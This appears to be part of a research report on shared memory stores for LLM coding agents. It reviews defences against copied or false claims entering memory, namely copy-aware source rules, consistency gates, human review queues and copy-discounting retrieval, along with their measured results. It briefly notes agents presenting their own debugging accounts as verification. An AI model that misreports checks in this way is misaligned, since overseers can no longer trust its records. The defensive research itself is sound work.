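The Correlated Promotion Benchmark included an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method. For three of the four models, the adaptation made exactly the same decisions as the two-source rule. Both used the same test for near-identical text, so this result is weak evidence of how well shared mistakes would reveal copying in a larger store.

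### When all the copying is known

A program that tracked each record's lineage wouldn't have to infer copying. It could apply the strict definition in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), under which two records support a claim independently only if each leads back to at least one recognised original source and they have no original source in common. All five records about the checkout test lead back to one note, so they count once, however different their wording.

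Li, Wang and colleagues tested how much this knowledge could help by telling the two-source rule which sources had copied others, information a real policy would not have. With Qwen and Claude, the rule then stopped every false claim supported only by a source and its copy, including those with an official label. But when a claim had two separate sources, the rule accepted it about as often when it was false (19 of 20 runs) as when it was true (18 of 20). It also accepted none of the true claims in 40 runs where the second source was a copy of the first.

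Knowing who copied whom shows how many separate sources there are, but not whether they are right. In this test, the researchers gave true and false claims the same kinds of support, so no rule based only on the number of sources could have told them apart. Outside the benchmark, two separate sources will usually agree on a truth more often than on a particular falsehood, so counting sources is still useful.

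Separate sources can also be wrong for the same reason. If two coding agents each run the checkout test on the same overloaded server, both may see it fail at random. Their records lead back to two different test runs, so they pass the definition in *Stored Is Not Supported*, even though the server caused both errors. A two-source rule would also reject the sixth agent's 50 runs on a working machine because they are a single source, although they are better evidence than the old note.

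### What a consistency check can catch

Some policies compare a claim with its source instead of counting sources. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a language model rates five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports a proposed fact. The program stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 average 0.78, so it would store that fact.

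A gate that checks each record against its source can catch errors an agent makes when it writes the record. If Alice's graduation year is 2012 in the source but 2015 in the record, the gate can detect the contradiction. A policy that favours new or useful information would miss it, because the wrong date is just as new and looks just as useful.

Zhang and Li tested the gate on sets of facts in which half the facts had one wrong detail. With Qwen2.5-32B, the share of stored facts that were wrong fell from 50% to 1.2% on short synthetic texts. On two sets of longer conversations, it fell only to 34.1% and 36.7%. Those percentages imply that the gate stored 15 of 50 wrong facts in the first conversation set and 22 of 41 in the second. In the first conversation set, it also rejected 42% of the correct facts, many of which the speakers had only implied or spread over several remarks.

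The conversation tests also made the gate's decisions easier. The program had already put the correct version of every tested fact into memory, and the gate looked up related memories before deciding. A working agent may have no correct version to compare with. Zhang and Li recommend the gate for facts taken from documents and software tools rather than from long conversations, so it would suit coding agents.

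However, the gate can't catch a source that is itself wrong. The old note does contain the claim that the checkout test is unreliable, so a faithful record of it should pass. Li, Wang and colleagues found this problem with A-MemGuard, another published consistency check, which compares a claim with its cited sources and the five most similar records in the store. It rejected 18% of false claims from Llama's agents, 1% from Gemma's and none from Qwen's or Claude's, although it withheld about half of all claims from Claude's agents, including a third of the true ones.

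### Sending doubtful claims to people

A policy can also leave the hard cases to a person. In *When Not to Write Memory* (July 2026), Qi, Xu and Li present GovMem, which was designed for cases like the checkout note, where five agents may be repeating one outdated claim. It works in four steps:

1. It gathers similar observations into one proposed memory and keeps a record of where each came from.
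2. It groups the observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, so that they don't count as separate support.
3. It looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies, such as which version of the software.
4. It stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

Qi and colleagues tested GovMem on 120 proposed memories from their own project, which people had labelled as safe to store or not. A claim counted as safe only if its evidence was independent or verified, its scope was clear and storing it wouldn't mislead a later agent. The main measure was false promotion, the share of stored claims that weren't safe. It fell from 37.1% with a policy that checks only sources and scope to 3.2% with GovMem, but GovMem sent 69% of the claims to review. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

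| Policy | Safe claims stored (of 67) | Other claims stored (of 53) | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store whatever agents repeat | 67 | 53 | 0 |
| Check sources and scope | 66 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 65 | 7 | 45 |
| GovMem | 30 | 1 | 83 |
| Review all claims without independent support | 59 | 2 | 59 |

The rule in the last row is much simpler than GovMem. It sends a person every claim that lacks independent support and applies the source and scope check to the rest. It let in one more unsafe claim than GovMem but stored almost twice as many safe ones, with less work for reviewers. The GPT-5.5 judge needed even fewer reviews but stored seven unsafe claims. The best choice depends on how much harm a false record can do and how much time people have to check claims. GovMem's low error rate is uncertain because it stored only 31 claims. On the 35 claims held back from its development,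 false promotion was 11.1%, or one error in nine stored claims.

The results were worse for claims taken from two outside coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. People reviewed 133 proposed memories and judged none safe to store automatically. They rejected 114 and left 19 for further review. Eleven of the rejected claims had passed an automatic check for verification. The supposed verification was usually routine output from a testing tool, a list of files, a failed edit or the agent's own account of its debugging.

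Qi and colleagues picked the 133 claims from a pool of 361 because they were risky or borderline, so the sample was not typical. The two reviewers agreed on only 58.6% of the labels before resolving their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.208, which is not far above chance. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a claim or keep it for review, and they never both called a claim safe. The finding that none was safe is therefore more reliable than the split between 114 and 19. If two people who study the question disagree this often, a review queue needs clearer rules to give consistent decisions.

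Qi and colleagues prepared a test of whether false memories harm an agent's later work, but had not run it. Their results therefore measure only what enters the store.

### Weighing records when an agent reads them

A store can also accept copies and discount them when an agent looks something up. CAMA, from *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026), does this with a trained model that sorts the retrieved records into groups, one for each underlying piece of evidence. The grouping depends on the question, because two records from one source may repeat the same fact for one question and supply different facts for another. The model uses the text of the records and, where available, their lineage.

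A record can belong partly to several groups. For each group j, CAMA takes the strongest membership of any record as the group's presence eⱼ, a number between 0 and 1. Extra copies therefore don't increase the group's presence just by being there. It then turns the presences into shares and calculates the effective number of sources N:

pⱼ = eⱼ / (e₁ + e₂ + …)

N = (Σ pⱼᵅ)^(1/(1 − α)), which is 1 / Σ pⱼ² for α = 2, the value they use

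Suppose an agent asks whether the checkout test is reliable and retrieves all six records. The five records based on the note have different wording, so CAMA at first sorts them into three groups with presences of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The sixth agent's record forms a fourth group with a presence of 1. The shares are 0.294, 0.235, 0.176 and 0.294, and

N = 1 / (0.294² + 0.235² + 0.176² + 0.294²) ≈ 3.9

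If CAMA then traces the five records to the note behind all of them, the six records reduce to two groups, with one source on each side. Each group has a presence of 1 and a share of 0.5, so N = 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.

To choose an answer, CAMA averages the support within each group, so having five records instead of one gives a group no extra weight. It also weights each group by its estimated reliability, which depends on whether the records are direct observations, how reliable their authors have been and what type of source they came from. A direct test of the checkout page could therefore outweigh the old note.

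If there are too few effective sources or no answer is clearly ahead, CAMA looks for missing evidence by searching again with a different query or tracing a record to its parent, up to three times in total. This matters because copies of the note could crowd out the sixth agent's record.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues tested CAMA on questions where copies of a wrong answer outnumbered the independent records supporting the right one. On one benchmark, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, CAMA gave the right answer 71.2% of the time, compared with 33.5% for majority voting and 60.7% for the best competing method. A majority vote over all the records would get every one of these questions wrong, so the vote presumably included only some of the copies. Adding copies changed CAMA's answer in 7.8% of cases and the majority vote's in 44.8%.

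The grouping contributed most. Without it, CAMA recovered the right answer in 48.2% of cases, compared with 63.4% without lineage to guide the grouping, 64.8% without the ability to trace records and 66.7% without new searches. CAMA makes about four times as many model calls per question as plain retrieval and processes nearly five times as much text.

The experimenters made these copies by paraphrasing and summarising existing records, not by letting agents talk to one another, and they tracked which record each copy came from. They also added independent records with relevant evidence. In a real store, agents may mix several sources in one record or fail to name any, and there may be no independent evidence to find. Lin, Yuan and colleagues' results therefore show that CAMA can discount copies of a known kind, but it could perform considerably worse on a store that agents have filled themselves.

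### Removing a claim later

Even a careful policy will accept some claims that are false and some that become false later, like the note about the checkout test. Shared stores therefore also need a way to withdraw records. The store in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark allowed claims to be contested, downgraded or replaced in every round, but none of the policies used this, and none of the 1,695 false claims that entered across all the runs was corrected.

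Deleting a harmful entry may not be enough to undo its effects. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from records of its earlier work, including records produced by harmful skills. Removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

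Deleting the old note leaves the five records about the checkout test, along with any general lesson an agent has drawn from them, such as "rerun failed tests before looking for a bug". Agents can learn from a refutation or a broadcast that the claim is wrong, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but neither identifies the lessons that depend on the claim. To find those lessons, the program needs the same lineage it would use to recognise copies.
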